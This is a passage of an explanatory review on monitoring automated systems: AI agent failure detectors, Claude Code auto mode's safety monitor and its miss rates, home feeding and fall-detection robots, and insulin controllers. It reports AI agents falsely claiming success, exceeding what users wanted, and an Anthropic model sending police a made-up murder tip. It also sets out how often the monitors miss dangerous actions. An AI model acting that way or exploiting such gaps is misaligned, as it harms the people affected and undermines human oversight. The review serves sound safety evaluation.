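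The same threshold also raised false alarms on 46 of the 290 runs that had originally succeeded. When the researchers reran those with Claude Opus 5 on call, eight failed, two of them without any intervention. Overall, the number of completed tasks rose by 15, from 290 to 305. Ending the run at each alarm instead, with a threshold tuned to a 10% false-alarm rate, would have cut the agent's output by 28% but reduced the share of completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%.

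Refusing an impossible task in advance was much cheaper than trying to rescue it. The check before each run rejected 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones, at an average cost of less than one cent. Each of the seven that got through cost about 37 cents and ended in a false claim of success.

### Agents that go round in circles

Some failing agents repeat the same few actions for a long time. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built a monitor to detect this. They reduced each message in an agent's log to a label such as "search", "edit" or "submit" and recorded which labels followed which. The result is an automaton like those used to check written rules, but built from recorded runs, including failed ones. It has one state per label, plus a start state. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, the second search returns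 it to the "search" state, forming a loop.

The automata had between 7 and 43 states across 12 public datasets, and replaying a whole run took a few thousandths of a millisecond. The monitor raises an alarm when the cycle rate, a measure of how much the agent loops, passes a threshold. On runs of SWE-agent, a program that tries to fix reported software bugs, Cho and colleagues report these two settings among others:

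| Cycle-rate threshold | Precision | Failures caught | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 59% of the way through the run |
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 39% |

The results in the second row are less impressive than they look because 84.3% of these runs failed. An alarm on every run would have had a precision of 84.3% and caught every failure. The monitor's figures imply that it flagged about 85% of the failed runs and 72% of the successful ones. If only one run in ten failed, a monitor with the same rates would have a precision of about 12%, because there would be many more successful runs to trigger false alarms. Cho and colleagues suggest this setting for alerting a human operator, who would be interrupted in about 73% of runs at that failure rate.

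The paper's results on other datasets show the same dependence. The table uses a version of the monitor with a second rule, based on how many different states the agent has visited. The failure shares are derived from the paper's comparison of each precision with the precision of flagging every run.

| Runs | Share that failed | Precision | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, fixing software bugs | 84% | 85.9% | 95.5% |
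| Airline customer service | 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Shop customer service | 33% | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| SWE-smith, artificial coding tasks | 16% | 16.0% | 100% |

Only on the airline runs was the monitor clearly better than flagging everything. On the shop runs it was slightly worse.

The setting with 100% precision is more promising, but the test set seems to have contained only about 63 successful runs. Even with no false alarms in 63 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%. At that rate, if one run in ten fails, only about a fifth of the alarms would be correct.

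Looping is also a poor sign of failure for some kinds of work. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the successful runs looped more, perhaps because finding something on a website involves going back and trying another link. Even among the SWE-agent failures, 56% belonged to a group of fairly short runs that nearly always ended with the agent submitting a wrong answer. CURA missed much the same kind of failure on desktop tasks, so both monitors are better at detecting a stuck agent than a mistaken one.

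### Thresholds that follow the agent

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) describes a monitor for agents whose normal behaviour changes over time. The monitor combines measurements such as speed, cost, harmful output and user feedback into five scores. It compares each score with a moving average of its recent values, and uses Mahalanobis distance to check for unusual combinations of the five. A sudden rise in speed together with a fall in safety could set off an alarm even if neither change would alone.

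In simulations where agents drifted away from their assigned goal, this monitor took 5.6 seconds on average to raise an alarm, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. The false-alarm rate fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. Each experiment had only ten repetitions, and the 6.7 seconds saved for goal drift don't fully agree with the paper's figure of 2.3–3.9 seconds saved across all types of problem. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a real office assistant and had two people label the anomalies, but gives no separate results for them, so the evidence is essentially about simulated agents.

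A moving average follows slow drift, like the insulin monitor that updates its baseline from recent nights. With the paper's default setting, each new average is one quarter of the latest score plus three quarters of the previous average. If a score rises by 0.1 at every step, it never gets more than 0.3 above the average, however far the agent has moved from where it began. Shukla reports that the monitor caught 90% of simulated gradual drift at a 10% false-alarm rate, but slower drift would be harder to catch.

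### Auto mode in Claude Code

The largest deployment with published error rates is in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a second AI model monitors the agent and makes most of these decisions. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no check, but the monitor reviews most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, before they happen.

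The monitor works in two stages to save money. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again with extended reasoning. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the monitor to approve a dangerous action.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
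|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but causes more misses. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real sessions in which the agent went further than the user wanted. It is based on only 52 cases, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

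These rates are per action, whereas the figures for CURA are per run. At 0.4% per action, a run with 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors are independent. This is tolerable because a block doesn't stop the run. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way.

Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If the agent is running without a user interface, the system ends the run instead. This rule stops an agent that repeatedly attempts dangerous actions, but it relies on the monitor blocking each attempt. If the monitor has an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that tries three has a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

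Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with human reviewers. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approving had become a habit.

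Adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6% in this test, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode allowed. But these are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people do pay attention when the question is worth asking. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action.

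Error rates can be far worse on a different set of tasks. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used ambiguous instructions and had forbidden targets close to the permitted ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the authorised ones. Some of the missed actions were of a kind that never reaches the monitor, but 70% of the unauthorised actions that should reach it also got through. This is a second-hand account of only 253 actions, judged mostly by another AI model, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. It does suggest that auto mode is much weaker when the user's wishes are unclear.

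Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscriptions in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Incidents discovered late

Auto mode can block an action before it takes effect. Without such a check, a company may learn about the action long afterwards. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, according to AFP (*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The model was in an automated test that had it interact with randomly chosen websites, including one that collected information about unsolved killings. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

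The police had treated the message as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay unacceptable. Two days after alerting them, Anthropic published a report that describes other unintended actions, including submitting forms on websites. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and adds that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, none of which were processed. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It has switched off internet access in its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

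Submitting a form takes one step, so evidence has no time to build up. A monitor like CURA, which waits for signs of struggle, would probably not have raised an alert. A written rule against submitting forms to outside organisations during a test could have blocked the tip if each submission had been checked against the rule first.

Catching a problem within two hours can still be too late. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

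### The cost of monitoring many agents

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies lack the means to monitor as many agents as they are now deploying. Their example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities, credit histories and legal risks. Recording every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents would be impractically expensive. The records are also spread across several companies that don't share them, so the bank might not be able to reconstruct a run even if it paid for all the storage.

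The monitor's own computing costs are easier to reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's filters for harmful model outputs once added 23% to computing costs. Running a light check on everything, and a heavier one only on the small share it flagged, cut this to about 1%. Auto mode uses the same arrangement. CURA and the automata need even less computing because neither calls a language model while monitoring.

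People's time is harder to save. Suppose the bank processes 1,000 clients a day, 1% of the runs fail, and a monitor performs as CURA did at its 10% limit. It would raise about 65 false alarms a day and catch four of the ten failures. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, finding those four would take more than 11 hours of work a day. The reviewer would also need to know the field well enough to judge whether an agent was right to turn down a client.

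Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor each agent according to the harm it could do, so that one that summarises meetings gets less attention than one that checks loan applications. They also point to network security, where companies record only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling works for problems that recur, but it would almost certainly have missed a single message to the Philadelphia police, so companies need to check every action that reaches people outside the company.

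## What has been learned from monitoring robots and assistants in the home?

A household has one robot, a few days of recordings at most, and a supervisor who may be asleep, untrained or being fed by the robot, whereas a bank with 1,000 identical agents can record thousands of runs and train staff to answer the alarms. Results from one home are also a poor guide to the next, because the furniture, the light and the people are different.

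Normal behaviour at home is hard to define even without a robot. Fernandez-Carmona and Bellotto (2020), in *Wavelet-based Temporal Models of Human Activities for Anomaly Detection*, modelled daily routines from motion detectors and from contact sensors on doors and cupboards. In one of their examples, a person opens and closes the fridge repeatedly in the morning, but only on weekdays. A monitor that tracks only how often the door opens would treat the same burst of activity as normal at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The researchers therefore used wavelets, which split a signal into parts while preserving both how often something repeats and when it happens. Their system forecasts the activity at each time and compares the forecast with the sensor readings. They note that simpler monitors are very sensitive to a faulty or misplaced sensor, and that a forgotten wearable tracker creates false anomalies.

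The needs of the person using a robot can also change. For *FEAST* (2025), a feeding robot that users can adapt to their own needs, researchers interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. Some expected to control the robot differently as their energy fell during the day or as their illness progressed. Needs also differed between people. One wanted the arm to move as fast as possible for most of its path, while another had a breathing tube and had to eat slowly. A threshold calibrated on how quickly someone eats breakfast could therefore raise false alarms at dinner, when the same person is tired.

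### Feeding robots up to 2019

Early work on the feeding robot's monitor used problems staged in a laboratory. In *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2016) had five able-bodied people feed themselves yogurt with an early version of the robot. The participants rated 82 of 83 feeding movements as successful. The researchers then asked each participant to cause 10 anomalies on purpose, for example by pushing the arm, making a loud noise or refusing to open their mouth.

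The team tested its detector on the recordings afterwards, and it did better than earlier versions. Half of the 250 recordings contained an anomaly, a far higher share than at a real meal, so the test can't show how many alarms would be correct in someone's home. The researchers had also removed 14 outliers by hand because they disrupted the detector's training, but a monitor in a kitchen would have to handle outliers as they occur.

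In February 2017, the team took the robot to the California home of Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and cannot speak. He carried out more than 130 feeding runs over three days, in morning, evening and night-time light. The team wanted to see whether he could manage without help from experimenters or caregivers, but an experimenter still stood by with a stop switch.

From April to July, the first author ate with the robot on 22 days. Of 444 feeding runs, 16 failed. The causes included false alarms, a camera fault, tool collisions and a system freeze. Even if all 16 had been false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have been only 3.6%, or fewer than three a day for someone who eats 75 spoonfuls a day. But this user had built the system and could move normally, so he was unlikely to behave in ways it wasn't designed to handle.

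The main study, with eight people with motor impairments, began that November. To avoid false positives, Park and colleagues weakened two automatic protections for this study and relied on an experimenter who was always ready to stop the robot. They made the detector less sensitive, and they set the arm's controller to ignore contact readings from the touch-sensitive skin because a false reading could have changed the arm's movement.

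The study's 99 successes in 100 attempts are good evidence that the arm and the interface worked, but they don't show that the detector could replace the experimenter, because nobody tested it in that role. Participants' rating of how safe they felt, 4.5 out of 5, doesn't show this either, because the experimenter was in the room. A direct test would run the detector at full sensitivity, log its alarms without letting them move the arm, and compare them with the moments when the experimenter would have stepped in.

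The users were not a fully reliable backup either. The robot's stop button was on a touchscreen, and one participant with numb fingers often had trouble using the screen. Several people tapped it repeatedly because the buttons gave no feedback.

### Meals outside the laboratory

Researchers tested another feeding robot outside the laboratory in 2024, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). The robot is an arm that attaches to a wheelchair or hospital table and brings food to the user's mouth on a fork. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues first had six people with motor impairments eat a meal with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room (*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*). One researcher ate with them, another took notes, and a third watched the software, ready to stop it if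 necessary.

| Participant | Bites eaten | Problems the user solved | Physical interventions by researchers | Software interventions by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| P2 | 24 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| P3 | 31 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| P4 | 30 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| P5 | 23 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Jonathan Ko | 14 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **137** | **47** | **15** | **9** |

Researchers stepped in 24 times in about five hours of eating, or once every 12 minutes. They moved the plate, straightened the fork in the gripper or restarted code. A relative could do the first two, but probably not the third. The users solved about two-thirds of the recorded problems themselves, although pop-ups on P4's phone inflate that share. (The paper's text seems to swap the figures for P1 and P2, which wouldn't affect the totals.)

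The robot also failed to pick up food in 45 of 182 attempts. A monitor that called a caregiver each time would have been a nuisance, because the user could have the robot try again. The monitor should report missed food to the user and alert the caregiver only to problems that the user can't fix or that could hurt the user.

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. A researcher monitored the software throughout. An occupational therapist judged that his independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that a caregiver is on standby to help now and then. One caregiver did laundry during one meal and watched a film while he chewed during another. Most home supervisors would probably behave like this, watching the robot much less closely than an experimenter with a hand on the switch.

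Several of the problems came from the home itself. Light reflecting off Ko's forehead caused false face detections, so a caregiver put a cap on his head. In some lighting, detection became so unreliable that he didn't want the robot to approach him on its own. He steered the arm himself, and found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. Damage in transit had also shifted the camera slightly. Nanavati and colleagues calculate that an error of about three degrees could put the fork 5 millimetres off centre, enough for food to roll away.

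Such changes make a learned monitor difficult to calibrate. Ko checked and adjusted the robot's positions before every meal, so bites from different meals were not exchangeable, which conformal prediction requires them to be. A builder who calibrated the monitor on a single meal could set the false-alarm limit no lower than 1 in 32 if the meal had 31 successful bites, or 1 in 15 if it had 14.

The Washington robot relies on simple written rules instead. The arm stops moving if the force exceeds 1 newton near the face or 4 newtons elsewhere, with a much higher limit for spearing food. Sixty times a second, a separate program checks that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. The arm also stops if it receives no "all clear" for half a second.

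Nanavati and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia to list what can go wrong during a meal. A third of the entries concern the user, who might cough, change their mind or get drawn into a conversation. Users who control the robot by voice or with a mouth joystick can't do so while chewing, so they need a stop button they can press another way.

FEAST has also been used in people's homes. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a five-day deployment with two users who had helped develop the system. *FEAST* describes one emergency stop for the user and another for the experimenter, so the system was also designed for use with a researcher nearby. By default, if the user presses nothing for 10 seconds, the robot picks up the next bite, a step where a mistake does little harm. Before moving to the mouth, it waits for the user to confirm and then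 to open their mouth.

Users can change FEAST's behaviour in ordinary language, for example by asking it to move faster. A language model turns the request into new settings, and a program rejects any value outside a range the researchers chose in advance. The only steps a user can add are a pause, a wait for a gesture and a retreat. Normal behaviour can therefore differ from home to home while staying within limits the builder has checked.

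*WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to predict when a person is ready for a bite, and lets the user set the confidence threshold for the robot to proceed. A higher threshold means more waiting, while a lower one means the fork sometimes comes too soon. The person affected by both problems therefore chooses the balance between them. The system was trained on data from 14 people without motor impairments, and only two people with impairments have tested it.

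### The safety standard

In these studies, the designers chose the force limits and waiting times themselves. The current edition of the international standard for such robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014 and is being revised slowly. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), was circulated as a draft for a vote that ended in November 2024. It became a final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and was still listed as "not published" in 2026.

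According to the abstract of the ISO final draft, the new edition considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety, which concerns whether protective functions work when needed. It is not intended for medical applications, so it would not help someone building an insulin controller, and it might also exclude a feeding robot sold as a medical device. A protective stop is one in which the robot's safety system halts it without waiting for a person. Anyone designing one has to work from the 2014 text until ISO publishes the revision.

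### A robot dog that checks on its owner

Feeding robots need monitoring because of what they might do, but the system built by Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026) in *From Companion to Guardian* monitors the resident. A four-legged companion robot, the Unitree Go1, checks on older adults who may have fallen or lost consciousness. If the robot tripped someone, the system could notice the fall, but it does not check whether the robot is moving safely.

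A camera and a microphone supply four cues: a sudden drop of the body, lying down for 5 seconds, closed eyes for 5 seconds, and phrases such as "I fell". Each cue has a weight, and the weights add up to a risk score. The higher the score, the less time the resident has to answer.

| Cues present | Score | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes closed | 0.25 | 60 s |
| Lying down | 0.35 | 60 s |
| Lying down with eyes closed | 0.60 | 60 s |
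| Fall | 0.55 | 60 s |
| Fall, then eyes closed | 0.80 | 40 s |
| Fall, then lying down | 0.90 | 20 s |

When a check begins, the robot stops moving and raises its body, a yellow light comes on, and a speaker plays the question "Are you okay?" The resident can answer by voice or press one of two buttons. "Okay" ends the check, and "help" starts emergency mode at once. If the resident doesn't answer in time, the system sounds an alarm and sends alerts, which can include emails and text messages.

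New cues can bring the deadline forward, but only an answer can cancel it. This protects someone who collapses out of the camera's view after a fall. It also means a person who stumbles, gets up and leaves the room without answering will set off the alarm a minute later.

The researchers ran 105 automated trials, in which they sent made-up cues straight to the decision software. They also ran 25 physical trials, in which one researcher acted out falling, lying down and closing their eyes in front of a camera about 1.2 metres away. The system followed its rules every time. When the researcher fell and then lay down, emergency mode began an average of 27 seconds after the system first registered the fall. That figure excludes the time the camera took to detect the fall and the time a message would take to reach anyone.

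These trials tested whether the software applies its rules and tracks time correctly. Every physical trial was supposed to end in an alarm, so the trials could not measure a false-alarm rate. No older adults took part. Meng and colleagues argue that ordinary sitting is unlikely to look like a fall because older people usually sit down slowly, but they did not test this. They also suggest, but do not show, that people may accept a safety check more readily from a familiar robot. The camera is separate from the robot, which can't yet walk over for a closer look.

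Sleeping people remain an unresolved problem. When someone dozes off in a chair, their closed eyes start the 60-second check, and if they don't hear the question, the system goes into emergency mode. Meng and colleagues suggest repeating the question and taking account of the time of day or whether the person is on a bed or sofa. But a louder or repeated question wakes people from naps, and a monitor that ignores people lying in bed will miss a stroke that happens there.

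The rules can also cause the system to miss an emergency. After the resident says "okay", the system ignores the lying cue until they get up, so that a long rest doesn't lead to repeated checks. Suppose someone answers from the sofa with their face turned away from the camera, then loses consciousness an hour later. The camera can't see their eyes and there is no new fall, so the system doesn't check again.

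### From laboratory accuracy to alarms per day

Fall detectors can be highly accurate under controlled conditions, according to reviews that Meng and colleagues cite. Accuracy figures usually describe how a detector handles individual movements, but residents notice how many alarms they get each day. If a resident sits or lies down 100 times a day, a detector that correctly ignores 99% of these movements will still raise one false alarm a day.

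Real falls are much rarer. Meng and colleagues cite a World Health Organization figure that about one in three people over 65 falls each year. If this resident falls once every three years, the detector will raise about 1,100 false alarms for each fall. To raise only one false alarm a month, the detector could misjudge no more than one movement in 3,000. Laboratory tests are usually too short to establish an error rate that low.

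Laboratory tests can also overstate how many falls a detector catches. A researcher puts the sensor on the participants, and they fall where the camera can see them. At home, older people may forget to wear the device or find it uncomfortable. According to research cited by Meng and colleagues, many people with an alarm pendant don't press it in a real emergency because they don't want to burden others. An automatic detector doesn't require them to press anything, but if it calls a relative by mistake every day, they may switch it off for the same reason.

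Making the detector less sensitive is risky because people who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall are more likely to have complications or die. If the resident is awake, briefly checking with them first is better than calling a relative each time.

### Letting someone see into the home

Cameras can distinguish a nap from a collapse better than motion detectors can, but some older people refuse them because they don't want constant surveillance. Meng and colleagues' system processes images and sound on a computer in the home, without storing or uploading them. Its dashboard shows the current mode, the reason for the alarm and the time.

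This protects the resident's privacy but makes each false alarm harder to rule out. A son who learns that his mother is lying down and hasn't answered can't tell whether she is asleep, so he has to phone her, ask a neighbour or drive over. With a live picture he could tell in seconds, but it might also show her undressed. One compromise would be to allow camera access only after a check goes unanswered, limit it to a few minutes, and keep a record of who looked. The resident should agree to this in advance, since she can't during an emergency.

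A person operating a robot remotely needs a continuous view of what it is doing. In the 2016 feeding study, Henry Evans used a robot in Georgia to feed yogurt to an able-bodied person while he was at home in California. He reported that it worked well overall, although the robot's own video did not work. He also had a view from a second robot built for video calls. With only the first robot's camera, he would have been steering a spoon towards someone's face without seeing it. A remotely operated robot therefore needs a fallback action that works when video is lost.

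Evans was in control from the start, so the trial doesn't show how quickly a remote operator could take over after an alarm. A remote operator also couldn't fix every problem. Researchers stepped in 24 times during the Washington meals, and 15 of those times involved physical help such as moving the plate, so a household with a remote operator would probably still need someone nearby.

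## What has been learned from monitoring automated systems in health care?

An insulin controller makes 144 to 288 dosing decisions a day without human approval. When something goes wrong, a feeding robot can usually stop moving safely, but for someone with type 1 diabetes, neither giving insulin nor withholding it is safe for long. The pump also can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so if it has given too much, the controller can only stop adding more while the user eats sugar.

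In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) count 92 US recalls and 2.73 million adverse event reports for these systems over the past decade. The number of reports shows how widely the devices are used and how often something goes wrong around them, but it doesn't measure how many injuries they caused.

### Faults that a preset dose fixes, and faults it doesn't

When the automation fails, these systems return to a stored background dose, or the user doses by hand. Whether either fallback helps depends on which part has failed.

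| What goes wrong | Effect | Does the preset dose help? |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads too high | The controller gives too much insulin | Yes, once someone notices the error |
| The software miscalculates | The dose is wrong although the readings are right | Yes, if the preset rate suits the user |
| The tube leaks or is blocked | Less insulin arrives than the pump has logged | No, because the preset dose uses the same tube |
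| The user forgets to enter a meal | Glucose rises although the equipment works | No, because a meal needs extra insulin |

The controller receives similar data in the last two rows, since in both cases glucose rises and the usual dose doesn't bring it down. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026), which proposes a detector for unannounced meals, makes the same point about a malfunctioning pump or controller. An unannounced meal requires more insulin, but a leaking tube needs to be replaced, and someone who gives extra insulin through a partly working tube can't be sure how much of it has arrived.

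In a simulated case in *DiabAgent* (2026), an AI agent mishandled a recurring fault in insulin delivery. The agent managed the glucose of a virtual adolescent girl whose infusion site leaked intermittently. During leaks, only 15% of the insulin got through. The agent could give insulin, check the sensor against a blood meter and change the infusion set (the tube and the part that sits under the skin). It repeatedly blamed the weak response on unreported food or changing insulin needs, and changed the set only after nearly 13 hours, which restored delivery to 100%. When the leak returned on the second and third days, the agent did not change the set again. By hour 50 the sensor was at the top of its display range, and the agent gave another 2.5 units. It requested 60 extra doses over the whole episode.

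The only automatic check that blocked a dose was a minimum interval between doses, which rejected one of the 60 requests and allowed the rest. A monitor that counted doses without a matching fall in glucose could have alerted a person much sooner and told them to check the tube. This is one case, chosen because the agent did badly (it scored 47 against 66 for OpenAPS, an open-source controller), so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

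Software errors can be hard to detect from patients' outcomes. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) tested a new version of the dosing algorithm in Trio, an open-source system that its developers were rewriting in another programming language. The original algorithm contained bugs but still kept simulated patients' glucose in range most of the time. However, small errors could add up and push a calculation across a cut-off, after which the two versions gave different doses. Good overall glucose control is therefore weak evidence that each dose is right, and comparing the two versions' doses directly is a stricter test.

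### A monitor that takes the patient's state into account

Most controllers have fixed limits, such as a maximum dose. Homa Alemzadeh's group at the University of Virginia tested how well such limits protect people by simulating faults in OpenAPS, an insulin controller that has a maximum dose and adjusts itself. About a third of the faults still led to dangerously high or low glucose. The share ranged from 7% to 92% across ten virtual patients, so the danger from a fault depended heavily on the patient.

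In 2021, Zhou and colleagues described a monitor that sits between the controller and the insulin pump. It uses four quantities: the glucose level, how fast it is changing, the insulin still active in the body, and how fast that is changing. It checks these against 12 rules written in temporal logic. One rule forbids an increase in insulin when glucose is below target and falling while the active insulin is above a threshold and rising. Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), the reading is 105 and falling, and the active insulin is 3 units and rising, above the patient's threshold of 2.4. The monitor would block an increase of half a unit, even though it would be within any sensible dose limit.

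Clinicians and engineers can write the form of such a rule, but the threshold has to come from data. The researchers learned it from simulated nights with faults, setting it as close as they could to the conditions that came before harm. When they used only fault-free nights, the monitor gave no warning in 9% of the hazardous runs. For three example patients, thresholds learned from other people missed 21% to 28% of the hazards, while the patients' own thresholds missed at most 2%.

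The tests covered 17,640 simulated nights of about 12 hours each, with 20 patient profiles on two simulators. Each night counts as one run.

- **False alarms:** 12% of the hazard-free runs on one simulator and 10% on the other.
- **Misses:** about 1% or fewer of the hazardous runs.
- **Warning time:** about two hours on average before the hazard, at least 1.6 hours more than the monitors based on medical guidelines or on a model of the body gave.

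Two hours of warning is enough time to wake someone, and much more than is possible with a feeding robot. This much warning is possible because the body responds slowly, and a fault took about three hours on average to produce a hazard.

A decision tree, a simple kind of learned classifier, gave its alarms about 40 minutes earlier still, but raised false alarms in 56% of the hazard-free runs on one simulator and in nearly all of them on the other. The researchers then let each monitor correct the doses automatically, using the same crude method, which stopped insulin if there was too much and gave a fixed maximum if there was too little.

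| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused by false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware rules | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Model of the body | 4.3% | 123 |

When an insulin pump's monitor raises a false alarm, it changes the dose of someone who was fine. Even the best monitor prevented only about half the hazards, partly because the pump could only add insulin or withhold it.

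The group's later system, KnowSafe, corrects doses more carefully. One neural network predicts glucose for the next half hour and another for the next two hours. If either prediction leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the system plans a gradual return to the target and calculates the doses that should achieve it. It also warns the user, who can carry out the plan by hand or let the system do it. Zhou and colleagues report that this kept 92.8% of 6,545 hazardous runs safe. In the rest, glucose mostly went somewhat too high, and it never fell below 54 mg/dL, the level they treat as more severe. KnowSafe also intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% of 11,095 hazard-free runs, without causing a new hazard.

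The jump from 54% to 92.8% overstates the progress, because the two studies defined a hazard differently. The first used a risk score over a window such as an hour, and the second counted any run with a reading outside the range. The second study's own comparison is more useful. A rule-based system with the same medical knowledge prevented 50.9% of the hazards. A method adapted from self-driving vehicles prevented 85.4%, nearly as many as KnowSafe, but it intervened in 97% of the harmless runs and created new hazards in 21% of them.

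All the results on alarms and corrections come from simulation. Zhou and colleagues say they could not test the corrections on patients because it was too dangerous. They used real records, including more than 46,000 days of data from users of open-source systems, only to check the glucose predictions, since such records rarely contain hazards. The virtual patients neither ate nor exercised, and both papers assume in their main tests that the monitor receives accurate glucose readings. When the researchers also tampered with the sensor data, and a separate detector had to catch the tampering, KnowSafe's success rate fell to 88.7%.

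The false-alarm rates may also differ in ordinary use, because the hazard-free runs all contained an injected fault that happened to do no harm. An alarm in such a run is false under the paper's definition, even though something was wrong. The rate on ordinary nights could be lower, or it could be higher because of late dinners and evening exercise. If it stayed at 5.4%, a user would get about 20 false alarms a year.

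### When the alarm is the faulty part

Three US safety notices in 2025 concerned the parts of medical devices that warn the user. In two of them, the device responded to a fault in its alarm hardware by stopping insulin delivery.

| Device | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem Mobi pump | Software wrongly detects a failed vibration motor | An alarm goes off and insulin stops |
| Tandem t:slim X2 pump | Faulty wiring in the speaker | An alarm goes off and insulin stops |
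| Dexcom glucose receivers | Faulty speaker | The alert for dangerous glucose may make no sound |

The Mobi insulin pump has a motor that vibrates to get the user's attention, alongside audible alerts. The pump's software checks the current through this motor, which plays no part in delivering insulin. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice, some versions of the software could detect a motor failure where there was none. When this happened, the pump stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. By 4 November 2025, the manufacturer had reported four serious injuries and no deaths.

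On this evidence, stopping the pump was the wrong default for a suspected fault in one of its two ways of alerting the user. The pump could have continued the background dose and alerted the user with sound. A pump that can't warn its user may keep running while the tube is blocked or the insulin runs out, which is a reason to stop it. But going without insulin is also dangerous, and users will learn that the pump has stopped only through the remaining alarms.

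The fault in the t:slim X2 was real. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for that pump lists 59 injuries and no deaths, and the American College of Physicians' *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) adds 700 reports of high blood glucose or of events that needed medical care. According to Tandem Diabetes Care (2025), the error also ended communication with the glucose sensor, so users lost insulin delivery and the pump's glucose readings at the same time. Calculating a failure rate from these reports would require the number of pumps in use.

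The agency told users of either pump to keep another way of taking insulin ready, but did not tell them to stop using the pumps. It also asked t:slim users to turn on notifications in the phone app so that a second device could alert them. Tandem planned to add persistent vibration alerts and earlier detection of a failing speaker.

The Dexcom fault is the more familiar kind, in which the monitor works but nobody hears its alarm. A person who takes silence to mean that all is well can sleep through dangerously low blood sugar. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that uses insulin delivery as an example, lists other ways a warning can fail, including a lost signal and a flat battery.

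A fourth recall concerned the dosing decision itself. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of the agency's record, a software defect in some Tandem pumps paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause low glucose. A monitor between the controller and the pump is meant to stop this sort of command, provided the monitor doesn't share the defective code.

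### What regulators and the alarm standard ask for

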